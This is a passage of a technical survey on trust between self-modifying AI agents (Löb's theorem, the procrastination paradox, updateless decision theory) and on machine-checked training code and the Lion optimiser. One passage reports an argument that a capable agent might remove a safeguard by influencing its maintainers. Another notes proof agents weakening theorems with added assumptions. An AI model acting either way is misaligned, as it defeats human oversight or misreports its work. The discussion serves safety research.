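A consistent T can prove □φ → φ only for sentences φ that it can also prove. This doesn't help the parent trust its successor about actions the parent hasn't examined. If T proved the principle for all the successor's possible actions, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove that every one of them is at least as good as the fallback. Fallenstein and Soares point out that this would make the new fallback the worst possible policy.

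T can be sound despite the theorem. ZFC may well prove only true statements, and its users generally assume it does. But an agent reasoning inside ZFC can't use this assumption as a premise. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

Ahrenbach finds the same difficulty in formal logics of knowledge and belief, which contain no arithmetic. In S5, the most common logic of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, and an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. Once such an agent can consider sentences about its own knowledge, the ten steps apply with "knows" in place of "proves", so the agent knows everything. KD45, the usual logic of belief, assumes only that beliefs are consistent, but it collapses too. Ahrenbach argues against banning self-referential sentences, because people reason about them easily and standard definitions of common knowledge are self-referential.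 He offers two logics with weaker axioms that avoid the collapse. Another option is to give up the axiom that knowledge is always true, but he thinks this would need a philosophical defence, which he doesn't attempt.

### Why trust runs out

A stronger theory can include the claim that a weaker one is sound. Let T(0) be ZFC, and let each T(n+1) be T(n) plus the principle that whatever T(n) proves is true. These theories are all consistent, given a standard further assumption about very large sets. An agent that uses T(7) can prove the third condition for a successor that uses T(6), which completes the argument.

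That successor can approve one that uses T(5), and so on down to T(0). The agent at T(0) has only ZFC, so it cannot approve another proof-based successor by this argument. The original agent therefore gets seven rewrites, each producing a successor with a weaker theory than its predecessor's. Starting at T(1000) would allow a thousand. An agent could also start with a theory that lets it trust T(n) for every n, but its first successor would have to use some particular T(n), which would allow only n further rewrites.

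Self-improvement should do the opposite. Later versions would presumably be better at finding proofs, but they would have fewer axioms to work with. Fallenstein and Soares discuss the version with seven steps and don't consider it a satisfactory solution.

### The button that nobody presses

Trusting a successor without a proof that the trust is justified can be dangerous. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with an agent whose only goal is that someone presses a button at some time. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that its next version will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later, so waiting does no harm. Every later version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

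This is called the procrastination paradox. The argument depends only on enough trust in the successor's reasoning, not on the details of formal proof. Fallenstein and Soares report that versions of the argument had exposed problems in two attempts to get around the Löbian obstacle.

The obstacle helps here, because an agent that uses ZFC can't prove that waiting is safe and so falls back on pressing the button. Any method that restores trust between versions has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

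### Two constructions that avoid the countdown

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft describes two ways to avoid a fixed limit on the number of successors. One is to use an endless sequence of theories in which each theory T(n) trusts the next, T(n+1). In a simple version, T(n) is ordinary arithmetic plus the rule that if no number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then whatever T(n+1) proves is true. T(n) can prove the condition by computation, so its trust in T(n+1) is unconditional.

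The odd condition keeps the sequence consistent. Suppose ZFC contained a contradiction. From some number onwards the condition would fail, the rule would have no effect, and the theories would amount to plain arithmetic, which is true. Working backwards, each earlier theory would then be true as well. This argument can be carried out in ZFC, so ZFC proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, every T(n) is consistent". Now suppose some T(n) were inconsistent. ZFC could prove that too, and would therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, this is possible only if ZFC is inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, every T(n) is too.

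These theories are consistent, but the button example shows that they prove something false. Agent n uses T(n) and presses the button unless T(n) proves that some later agent will. T(n) can prove that agent n+1 either presses it or has a proof in T(n+1) that a later agent will. Since T(n) trusts T(n+1), it proves in either case that some agent after n will press the button. This holds for every n, so no agent ever presses it.

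In a separate 2013 report, Benja Fallenstein showed that an endless sequence of theories can be sound if each theory trusts the next only about statements of the form "for every number m, such-and-such holds", where a computer can check each case. If the environment is computable, "Up to time m, the AI does not destroy the world" fits this form. The form excludes "Someone will press the button eventually", because no finite amount of waiting could refute that statement.

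Fallenstein and Soares outline how to fit expected utility into this form. They give later rewards less and less weight, chosen so that the weights have a finite sum. If each reward is between 0 and 1, the rewards after time m can add at most the sum of the weights after m. A comparison of two infinite futures then becomes a list of comparisons, one up to each finite time. The agent can approve successors indefinitely if its utilities and weights are computable and it gives less weight to the distant future.

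The draft's other construction, parametric polymorphism, lets a parent and its successor use the same theory. It adds a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and a rule that if κ is above 0 and the theory proves a statement about κ, then the statement holds for κ − 1. The agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action is safe for κ steps.

When the parent considers building such a successor, it has nothing to prove if κ is 0. If κ is above 0, the parent knows that the successor will act only on a proof of safety for κ steps, and the rule lets it conclude that the successor's action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Building the successor takes one more step, which brings the total to the required κ. The successor can approve its own successor by the same argument, with no loss of axioms.

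The rule is sound for every value of κ, by induction. It makes no claim when κ is 0, so whatever the theory proves is true for κ = 0. That makes the rule true for κ = 1, and so on. Löb's theorem doesn't apply because the theory doesn't include the claim that what it proves is true at the same κ. The designers, who know that κ could be any number, can conclude that the agent is safe for any finite number of steps. But the agent has only the statement about κ, and a goal such as "eventually press the button" must still be stated in terms of a limited number of steps. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff acknowledge that their methods only partly solve the underlying puzzles, and they leave open what rule a self-modifying agent should use when it reasons with probabilities.

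### Weaver's objection and his alternative

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also asked whether a formal system could have at least a limited form of trust in itself. Such a system would prove that a statement holds for all numbers n whenever it proves that it can prove the statement for each n. Weaver shows that no consistent system with basic arithmetic and a mechanically checkable list of axioms can do this.

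His argument uses the statement "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". The system can prove that, for each n, it can prove this statement. If n doesn't encode such a proof, a finite computation confirms that. If n does, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including this statement. A system with the proposed kind of trust would then prove that no n encodes a proof of 0 = 1, and so prove its own consistency.

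One could change the rule for when the machine may act instead of changing its logic. Weaver suggests that if M may act when it proves A, it should also be allowed to act when it proves "A is provable". This handles the assistant's report and the proof that is too long to write out, but not statements about all n. It also fails if M proves "either A is true or A is provable" but can prove neither half, even though proving either one would permit the action.

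Weaver therefore introduces a new predicate, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification. In his system, any statement A implies "A is assertible", but the converse does not hold in general. For statements involving assertibility, he also drops the classical rule that every statement is either true or false. With these restrictions, the system proves that all its theorems are assertible, and even that its own consistency is assertible.

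An agent could then act on "A is assertible" as well as on A. It can conclude that whatever an assistant proves in the same system is assertible, without seeing the proof. Weaver proves that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical statement, or that a false arithmetical statement is assertible. Acting on assertibility is therefore safe for decisions that depend on arithmetical statements. The agent still cannot conclude from the assistant's report that A is true, so the designers have to accept assertibility as enough to act on.

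### The same obstacle in the Gödel machine

The Gödel machine is almost an agent of this kind. Fallenstein and Soares describe it as one whose fallback is to remain a Gödel machine and keep searching. The obstacle then affects both options the machine has to compare, rewriting itself and falling back.

When a Gödel machine evaluates a rewrite, it can't prove that a new Gödel machine with the same axioms will make good decisions, because it can't prove those axioms consistent. It could restrict itself to successors with weaker axioms, but then the axioms would weaken with each rewrite, as in the countdown.

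The machine has to prove that rewriting is better than the fallback of continuing as it is. But it can't prove that its present axioms are consistent. If they are inconsistent, it can prove any rewrite useful, so if it carried on, it might by luck choose the best possible one. Fallenstein and Soares argue that because the machine can't rule this out, it can't prove that any action is strictly better than carrying on.

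This even affects Schmidhuber's example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. A faster searcher reaches the next rewrite sooner, which helps only if that rewrite is good. A proof that covers the machine's whole future would therefore seem to need some trust in what the searcher will later prove. The global optimality theorem still holds, because it applies only after the machine has proved a target theorem. But Löb's theorem makes such proofs harder to find than Schmidhuber's examples suggest, at least for rewrites that leave a proof searcher in control.

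### Trust without proof

An agent that weighs probabilities doesn't need to be certain that its successor is right. Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if, given the opportunity, the first would not prefer to modify the second. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong did not show that probabilistic agents would preserve their own design. Fallenstein and Soares caution that a system Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle by using probabilities suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

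Demski and colleagues prove several results for agents that use updateless decision theory. Such an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it would be in. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Committing to pay is worth $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10). Agents that follow either of the two most common decision theories would refuse to pay once the coin had landed heads, so they would want to rewrite themselves before the toss. An updateless agent would pay anyway, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

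In the simplest version, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, which assigns an action to every possible observation. Some actions are self-modifications, which fix how the agent responds to certain observations. For any policy π, let eff(π) be the policy that looks the same from outside but involves no self-modification. If π has a robot rewire its own circuits with a soldering iron, eff(π) has it pretend to do so and then behave as if it had.

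The theorem assumes fairness, meaning that if two policies have the same effective behaviour, the agent expects the same utility from both. Under this assumption, an environment may penalise an agent for walking east, but not for being written in C++. Without some assumption like this, the environment could penalise agents for keeping their design.

The theorem states that under this assumption the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. The proof compares any self-modifying policy π with eff(π), a policy that has the same effective behaviour but doesn't modify the agent. By fairness, both have the same expected utility, so π can't be strictly best.

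The theorem shows that the agent has no reason to abandon its design, but not that it could recognise a better one. It also allows ties, so the agent might still rewrite itself when it has nothing to gain. Fairness excludes the usual reason for self-improvement, because a rewrite that makes the agent think faster has no value in this model unless it also changes the agent's actions.

Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with the result for another reason. The agent settles every choice in one calculation, so no earlier agent trusts a later one. No realistic agent could plan its response to every observation in advance. An agent that did would know exactly what its successor was going to do, so the result fails the Vingean Principle.

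### An agent that decides one step at a time

An agent can fail to coordinate with itself if it chooses a response only to the observation it has just made, without knowing what it will choose elsewhere. Suppose it has to choose a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it is told that this is the second choice and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it chose red the first time, red is worth $4 and green only $2. It may therefore choose red, and it would gain by rewriting itself as an agent that plans both choices together.

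Demski and colleagues first exclude such cases by assuming that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of that policy's actions at least as good as its own. Together with fairness, this implies that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. They criticise their own result because the agent trusts itself only through what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its decisions are good.

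Their third theorem gives the agent a better reason. Here a self-modification can fix only one later choice, and cannot force a further self-modification. The argument compares making the modification now with leaving the later choice open:

1. By a finer version of fairness, modifying itself is worth the same as pretending to and then making the forced choice anyway.
2. This is worth at most as much as the best combination of an ordinary action now and any action later.
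3. The agent expects at least as much value if its later self works out the second half of that combination as if it fixed that half now.
4. The agent is certain that the action its later self will judge best is the one that belongs to the best combination.
5. The agent already knows that its later self will take the action it judges best. So the best combination is worth no more than the best ordinary action now, with the later choice left open.

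The agent only has to know how it will choose later, not what it will choose. This satisfies the Vingean Principle much better, but the third step is demanding because the agent has to know or overestimate the value of its later choice before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* weakens this assumption by allowing the agent to misjudge that value by up to ε. The error does not grow in the remaining steps, so a self-modification never looks more than ε better to the agent than staying unchanged. The agent might still make the change. To prevent this, the error has to shrink towards zero for every self-modification at once as the agent learns, which the argument does not guarantee.

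The limit on self-modifications may also be hard to remove completely. Demski and colleagues expect that it can be relaxed considerably, but they note that an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change is, because it never sees all the consequences. They also want a better account of how an agent with limited computing time reasons about itself, and they hope to build on logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The early probabilities from logical induction can be almost arbitrary, which is a serious problem for an updateless agent because it bases its decisions on its initial beliefs.

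### Keeping the meta level fixed

Much of the difficulty disappears if the agent rewrites everything at the object level but never changes the verifier that checks those rewrites, or the verifier's theory T. No version then has to prove that T is sound before handing control to the next. The designers judge T's soundness once, from outside, and may use stronger assumptions than T contains. If the object level can still become very capable, this may be a much easier way to prove that a system keeps some desirable property.

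The drawback is that the system can't improve its verifier or adopt better axioms, and any mistake in either remains until people correct it. If changes to the object level alone can improve the system enough for its task, its designers don't need to solve the Löbian obstacle. They still need to solve it if the system is meant to redesign itself completely.

Demski and colleagues argue that a capable agent may want to remove a safeguard it has no permission to edit, and could try to do so by influencing the people who maintain the safeguard. They therefore recommend asking whether an agent would keep its safeguards if it could change them, even when its designers believe they have ruled out self-modification.

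## Training code checked in a proof assistant

If a system can change its weights but not its update rule, people can prove the rule's code correct once, before training starts. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) takes this approach with Certigrad, a training program written and verified in Lean.

Selsam and colleagues were motivated by how hard it is to notice bugs in training code. When a network trains badly, people tend to suspect noisy data, a poor choice of model or unstable arithmetic first. The paper cites a case from Theano, a machine learning library then almost ten years old, in which a model's loss (the error that training tries to reduce) kept growing partway through training. The developers ran experiments and compared other systems before they agreed that the cause was probably a bug, and they still hadn't found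 it when the paper came out.

### An error that leaves the loss curve looking normal

Suppose a program should minimise the loss (w − 1)² over a single weight w. The gradient is 2(w − 1), but the programmer forgets the 2. With step size η, each step should multiply w − 1 by 1 − 2η, but the wrong code multiplies it by 1 − η.

| Step size η | Correct code multiplies w − 1 by | Wrong code multiplies w − 1 by |
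|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | −2 | −0.5 |

At η = 0.1 both versions converge to w = 1. The wrong code produces exactly the loss curve that the correct code would produce at η = 0.05, so the mistake doesn't show in the curve. The wrong code also passes a test that the gradient is zero at the minimum. At η = 1.5 the wrong code converges while the correct code diverges.

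The same mistake does more harm if the loss has a second term. Suppose the programmer adds w² to keep the weight small. The total, (w − 1)² + w², is smallest at w = 1/2, where it equals 0.5. If the code omits the 2 from the first term's gradient, it computes (w − 1) + 2w and settles at w = 1/3, where the loss is about 0.56. Training still converges smoothly, and anyone who doesn't know that 0.5 is possible has no reason to suspect a bug.

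A correctness proof would fail in both cases. For the single-term loss, the theorem to prove is that for every w, the code returns the derivative of (w − 1)². Once the programmer applies the rules for derivatives, the remaining goal is w − 1 = 2(w − 1), which is false except at w = 1. Selsam and colleagues give a similar example with the function log(1 + eˣ). Their deliberately wrong program returns 1/(1 + eˣ) as its derivative, and the proof gets stuck at

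1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

The right-hand side is what the program should have returned.

A careful test would also catch the missing 2. The loss at w = 3.001 minus the loss at w = 2.999, divided by 0.002, is 4, but the code returns 2. Testing is harder in programs that make random choices, because a bug may only shift an average, and finding it can take a purpose-built statistical test.

### What Selsam and colleagues proved

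Lean is a programming language with tools for stating and proving theorems. Certigrad's code, its specification and its proof all use the same definitions, so nobody has to translate the program into a separate mathematical model. A small independent program can check the finished proof. People still have to read the specification to know what the proof establishes.

Certigrad trains models in the form of stochastic computation graphs. Each node in such a graph either calculates a value or draws a random one, and the cost is the sum of the values at the final nodes. The loss is the average cost over all possible draws. Calculating that average exactly is usually impractical, so a procedure called bprop estimates its gradient from one set of draws. For a single parameter θ, the main theorem is

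E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇θ E[cost(g, X)]

Here g is the graph, X stands for the values at its nodes, E is the average over the random draws, and ∇θ is the derivative with respect to θ. An estimate with this property is unbiased, meaning that single estimates may be far off but their average is right.

For example, let z be a normally distributed number with mean θ and variance 1, and let the cost be z². The loss is θ² + 1, so its gradient is 2θ. One unbiased estimate of this gradient is z²(z − θ). Another comes from writing z as θ + ε, where ε has mean 0, and differentiating the cost (θ + ε)² with respect to θ to get 2(θ + ε). At θ = 1 both estimates average 2, but the first has a variance of 30 and the second only 4. Certigrad can automatically rewrite a graph into the second form, and Selsam and colleagues proved that the rewriting is sound.

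They started the proof before they had a working program. Their first version of bprop just returned zero, and they filled it in as the proof showed what each part had to return. They then wrote a faster version that reuses intermediate results, and proved that it computes the same thing. The code for this was short, but the proof exposed two mistakes in it.

The proof also exposed conditions missing from the specification. The graph must be well formed, certain derivatives and integrals must exist, and it must be valid to move the derivative inside the integrals. Selsam and colleagues wrote a program that tries to prove these conditions for a given model, and used it on the model they trained.

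That model was a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data into a random code and reconstruct the data from it. They trained it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and compared Certigrad with TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library. The loss fell at the same rate in both, and Certigrad took 7 per cent longer per pass through the data. The proof adds no running time because Lean checks it during development. Both programs used the Adam optimiser to turn gradients into changes in the weights, a step that the theorem about bprop does not cover.

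### What the proof takes for granted

Selsam and colleagues assumed the usual properties of the real numbers and integration as axioms, rather than constructing either from first principles. This is risky because a single false axiom can make every theorem provable. For example, the harmless-looking axiom x/x = 1 leads to a proof that 0 = 1 if it also applies to x = 0. Their first axioms left out conditions about integrals. When they added these, the main theorem gained two preconditions, but the program did not have to change.

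The theorem is about exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, subtracting 0.00000001 from 1 gives 1, so a weight can stop changing even though its gradient is not zero. Selsam and colleagues acknowledge that switching to floating-point numbers technically invalidates the specification. They also leave matrix operations to Eigen, a C++ library, and assume that its results match the operations in their proof. The guarantee also depends on the C++ compiler, the software that runs Lean programs and the processor all working correctly.

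*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) deals with some of this. It presents a library for building and training neural networks in Lean 4. The main theorem about gradients covers any network built from supported operations, provided that the derivative rule for each operation is correct. This theorem is also about real numbers, but the library defines 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit. George and colleagues proved that, for core operations, this arithmetic gives the exact result, rounded, as long as no number becomes too large to represent.

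This arithmetic is very slow. One stage in the design of a neural controller took about 1,212 seconds with it and 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python. TorchLean can also run on graphics processors, but the proofs don't cover the code for them. George and colleagues explicitly assume that this code agrees with the Lean definitions, which users can test.

Large language models add another difficulty because engineers split their training across many processors. This changes the order in which the processors add numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. *AutoParallel* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model with the same software but two ways of dividing the work. Over the last 100 of 1,000 steps, the losses differed by 0.82 per cent on average. A bug with a smaller effect would be hard to find by comparing loss curves.

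Engineers can compare gradients instead, as in *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), which explicitly does not claim to fully prove numerical equivalence. According to *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026), the 2025 tool TrainVerify goes further and verifies that a distributed training plan is mathematically equivalent to the model's specification.

### A correct update may not converge

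Gradient descent on (w − 1)² diverges when the step size η is above 1, even if the gradient is correct. With a suitable step size, unbiased gradient estimates still don't guarantee convergence to the minimum. Suppose a program tosses a coin and uses the gradient of (w − 1)² for heads and of (w + 1)² for tails. The average loss is w² + 1, which is smallest at w = 0, and the estimate is unbiased at every fixed w. But if the program tosses the coin only once and reuses the result at every step, w converges to 1 or −1.

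A convergence proof needs the estimate to be unbiased at the weight training has reached, given everything that has happened so far. *ProofLoom* (Wang, Li and Yuan, 2026) points to a textbook proof that infers this from another kind of unbiasedness without justifying the step. In Lean, the step requires a precise account of how the program draws each sample.

Shangtong Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved convergence in Lean for two methods of learning from rewards. One is Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for less. After a reward r and a move to state s′, it replaces q(s, a) with

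q(s, a) + α(r + γ max q(s′, b) − q(s, a))

where α is the step size, γ is the discount on later rewards, and the maximum is over the possible next actions b. Zhang proved that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1.

The other method, linear temporal-difference learning, estimates the value of each state as a weighted sum of its features. Zhang proved that the weights converge to the solution of a particular equation. That solution may not give the true values if the features cannot represent them.

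Both proofs follow a measure z of the squared distance from the solution. They show that, on average, an update with step size T leaves z at no more than

(1 − T)z + CT²

for some constant C. The first term shrinks the error and the second adds noise. If the step sizes add up to infinity, the shrinking can remove an initial error of any size. If their squares have a finite sum, the total noise is limited. Step sizes of 1/(t + 2)^ν at step t meet both conditions for any ν above 1/2 and up to 1. Zhang's theorems require ν to be between 2/3 and 1, because the method for handling samples that depend on earlier ones needs the narrower range.

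The theorems also require finitely many states and actions and a fixed policy for choosing actions. That policy must eventually be able to lead from any state to any other without locking the agent into a regular cycle. The proof does not cover neural networks or agents that change their behaviour as they learn. Zhang also marks the linear update in Lean as "noncomputable", which means Lean does not generate a program from it. The theorem is therefore about a mathematical rule, and anyone who runs the method needs separate evidence that their code computes it.

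Earlier work in other proof assistants had proved a general theorem, which implies that an older form of Q-learning converges. In that form, which practitioners rarely use, the step size depends on how often the agent has tried each action in each state.

Machine-checking such proofs is useful because published ones contain errors. Zhang cites a peer-reviewed paper whose authors later reported that one of its major results was entirely wrong. Wang and colleagues used language-model agents to formalise 33 optimisation algorithms with their convergence or error bounds, including AMSGrad, a variant of Adam. They found 28 errors, gaps or mismatches in the published sources. This is quick progress, because in November 2025 Zhang judged that language models could not complete a project like the Q-learning proof with little human help.

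Lean can check that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem is the one in the original paper. When an agent gets stuck, it can make the theorem provable by adding an assumption. Wang and colleagues use a separate agent, running on the same language model, to review such changes. In a trial on 43 obstacles, the system made one incorrect repair with the reviewer and six without it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated errors by the reviewer can still shift a theorem away from its source.

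The label "machine-checked" can also cover only part of an argument. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) applies it to every result, but assumes the statistical content instead of deriving it. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026) has Lean proofs for the algebra of a learner that updates continuously, but only ordinary written proofs for the probabilistic statements. *The Exact Time-Uniform Rate Frontier for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) comes with Lean proofs for stochastic gradient descent on smooth convex losses. A convex loss has no separate valleys where training could get stuck, but the losses of neural networks are generally not convex.

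### A converged model may behave badly

Training can converge to the exact minimum of the loss and still produce a bad model. For example, if the data were measured wrongly, w = 1 may be the wrong weight even though it minimises (w − 1)² and every proof about the gradient and convergence remains valid. Proving that a trained model behaves well requires stating what it should do and checking that property for its actual weights.

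George and colleagues did this for a classifier of handwritten digits that scores each possible digit with a weighted sum of 64 input values. If no input value changes by more than 0.02, the difference between two scores changes by at most 0.02 times the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. If the correct digit's score exceeds each other score by more than this amount, the classification cannot change. The classifier was right on 349 of 360 test images, and Lean's check certified 318 of them against all such changes. Larger networks are harder to certify. TorchLean's own methods certified only 6 of 30 problems from a standard type of verification benchmark.

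Such a certificate covers one set of weights, so further training requires a new certificate. Controllers that must stay safe while they learn need a proof that covers every update.

One can also bound a model's average error on new data, usually by assuming that the new data come from the same source as the training data. *AI4SLT* (2026) develops some of the statistical theory for this in Lean. Wang and colleagues formalised such a bound for sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that searches for weights where small changes barely raise the loss. The published theorem assumes that random changes of a certain size to the weights do not lower the average loss, but its proof uses the same assumption for smaller changes.

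A counterexample has a single weight and a loss of 0.4 before any change. Random changes with a standard deviation of 2 raise the average loss to about 0.473, so the published assumption holds. But the proof needs the assumption to hold at a standard deviation of about 0.75, where it fails because the average loss drops to 0.382. The corrected theorem makes the assumption at this smaller scale.

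## The Lion optimiser, found by program search and explained afterwards

Certigrad's code could be proved to follow the intended rule because that rule was known in advance. When an update rule comes from a program search, there is no such specification, only code that did well in trials. Researchers at Google and UCLA found Lion, an optimiser like Adam, this way in 2023. Google was using it in production before anyone had worked out what it converges to. Mathematicians were later able to work this out, largely because the rule is only six statements long.

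Real, Liang and colleagues showed in *AutoML-Zero* (2020) that a search can start from empty programs and arrive at neural networks trained by gradient descent. The search also found refinements, such as step sizes that shrink over time when a task needed faster convergence. These were toy tasks. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), Xiangning Chen, Liang and colleagues wanted an optimiser that would beat the standard ones on large models.

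### Searching through programs

Each candidate in the search is a function with five inputs: the weights w, the gradient g, two memory variables m and v, and the step size. It returns new values for m and v and an update, which the training program subtracts from the weights. The function is a list of assignments such as m = interp(g, m, 0.9), which sets m to 0.1g + 0.9m. Each assignment applies one of about 45 mathematical functions. Xiangning Chen and colleagues left out loops and conditions because these did not improve results in early experiments.

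A program without loops always finishes, so the halting problem doesn't arise. Before running a candidate, the search goes through its statements with labels in place of numbers. This reveals type errors, statements that don't affect the output, and candidates that repeat an earlier computation. By the end of a search, about 89 per cent of candidates were repeats, and reusing their old scores cut the computation required roughly tenfold.

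The search starts with a population of 1,000 copies of AdamW, a version of Adam that was the usual choice for large models. In each cycle it picks two programs at random, copies the better one and makes a random change to the copy. The change can insert a statement, delete one, or alter one input to a function. The new program then replaces the oldest one in the population. For comparison, the researchers tried more than 2 million random programs, and the best was clearly worse than AdamW.

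The search scored each candidate program by using it to train a small model for up to 20 minutes on one chip. One of these proxy tasks was to train a three-layer image classifier on a tenth of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The intended uses could be more than 10,000 times larger, and a program can keep improving on the proxy while getting worse on bigger tasks. This happened early in the search in about half of 50 runs. The researchers therefore added an acceptance gate made entirely of tests, which ran the best programs on tasks 10 and then 100 times larger and dropped any that failed to beat the baseline. The whole search used about 3,000 chip-days.

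### From 21 statements to six

The winning program had 21 statements. Eight of them had no effect on the output, and the search removed these automatically. Xiangning Chen and colleagues cut the other 13 to six by hand.

Some of this was algebra. The program divided m by the square root of m², which is just the sign of m: +1 if m is positive and −1 if it is negative. It also mixed the gradient into its memory twice, with constants near 0.9 and 1.1. One mixing step does the same job, because

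1.1(0.9v + 0.1g) − 0.1g = 0.99v + 0.01g

The second constant was about 1.109, which gives 0.998 instead of 0.99, so the published rule is not exactly the program that won the search. The researchers also removed two functions, arcsin and clip, because they saw no loss of quality without them.

With step size η, the resulting rule does the following for each weight:

1. c = 0.9m + 0.1g
2. s = sign(c)
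3. m ← 0.99m + 0.01g
4. w ← w − η(s + λw)

Line 1 combines the current gradient with m, a running average of past gradients. Line 2 keeps only the sign of the result, so a weight with a tiny gradient gets as large a push as one with a huge gradient. Line 3 updates the running average. Line 4 moves the weight by η against the sign and shrinks it slightly towards zero. λ sets the strength of this shrinking, called weight decay.

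Lion stores one running average per weight, while AdamW stores two. Training one image model took 8 chips with Lion and at least 16 with AdamW, and Lion raised that model's accuracy on ImageNet from 75.5 to 77.4 per cent. On some diffusion models, which generate images, Lion reached AdamW's final quality in less than half the steps. But an older type of image network improved by only 0.1 percentage points, and language models trained on a very large dataset predicted text no better than with the usual optimiser. The researchers expected no advantage when each step uses fewer than 64 examples.

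### Where Lion settles

Lizhang Chen, Liu and colleagues showed in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts* (2023) that Lion minimises the loss subject to the limit that no weight is larger than 1/λ in absolute value. This limit does not appear in the six statements.

Take a single weight x with loss (x − 3)²/2, and let λ be 0.5. The loss is smallest at x = 3, but the limit is 1/0.5 = 2. If x starts at 0, the gradient x − 3 is negative, so s is −1 and line 4 becomes

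x ← x + η(1 − 0.5x)

At each step, the sign term raises x by η and the decay term lowers it by 0.5ηx. At x = 2 the two cancel and x stops changing, although the gradient there is still −1. With η = 0.1, each step removes 5 per cent of the remaining distance to 2, so x is about 1.99 after 100 steps.

If λ is 0.25 instead, the limit is 4, so x can reach the minimum at 3. The decay term still pulls x down there with a strength of 0.75. The sign term can only be +1 or −1, so it cancels this pull only on average, by pushing x up in seven steps out of eight. x then hovers near 3, and stays closer to it when the steps are smaller.

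An ordinary penalty on large weights behaves differently. Adding λx²/2 to the loss would also put the minimum at 2 for λ = 0.5, by coincidence, but at 2.4 for λ = 0.25. Lion's weight decay doesn't change the answer until the limit excludes the minimum. Lizhang Chen and colleagues therefore recommend the largest λ that keeps the minimum within the limit, 1/3 in this example, because stronger decay brings the weights within the limit sooner. A larger λ raises the training loss somewhat, though it may help the model on new data.

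Line 4 alone is enough to prove the limit. Suppose ηλ is at most 1 and w is within the limit. Shrinking leaves w at no more than (1 − ηλ)/λ in size, and the sign term adds at most η, for a total of at most 1/λ. The limit is therefore an invariant. The proof doesn't use the loss or the gradient, so it holds even if the gradient code contains a bug. Liu points out in *A Lyapunov Analysis of the Lion Optimizer* that a weight that starts outside the limit moves towards it, and that its excess shrinks by at least a fraction ηλ at every step. When Lizhang Chen and colleagues trained an image classifier with λ = 10, all its weights were within the limit of 0.1 after about 200 steps.

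The limit has little effect on some models. Xiangning Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for a language model with 7.5 billion weights. That allows weights of up to 100, which is probably far larger than any the model would have reached without the limit.

### The Lyapunov argument

The invariant shows that the weights stay within the limit, but not that training makes progress. The loss can rise for a while because m still points in the direction of old gradients. Liu compares this to a ball rolling in a bowl. The ball may gain height as it climbs the far side, but friction steadily reduces its total energy until it comes to rest. Total energy is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that depends on the system's current state and never increases as the system runs. If it also has a lower bound, it can't keep falling at a steady rate forever.

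A simplified version of the proof for Lion treats the steps as continuous motion and uses m in place of c. For one weight x with loss f(x) and slope f′(x), and with convenient units of time,

- x changes at the rate −(sign(m) + λx), and
- m changes at the rate f′(x) − m.

The Lyapunov function is

H = f(x) + |m| + λxm

Within the limit, λx is between −1 and 1, so |m| + λxm is never negative and H is never below the loss. Differentiating H and putting in the two rates makes the terms with f′(x) cancel, which leaves

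rate of change of H = −(1 + λ)(|m| + λxm)

This is never positive, and it is zero in only two cases. Either m is 0, which can last only where the slope of the loss is also 0, or x is at the limit and m is pushing it outwards. These are exactly the places where minimising the loss within the limit would have to stop. The example with λ = 0.5 is the second case, with x = 2 and m = −1, so |m| + λxm = 1 − 1 = 0.

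The full proof covers any number of weights and includes the extra share of the current gradient in line 1. Its continuous version replaces the sign with a smooth function, but a second theorem covers discrete steps and the sign itself. H can rise slightly at each discrete step, so this theorem guarantees convergence only up to an accuracy that depends on the step size. It also assumes the exact gradient of a smooth loss, whereas training normally estimates the gradient from a batch of examples. A point where the slope is zero need not be the lowest point of the loss.

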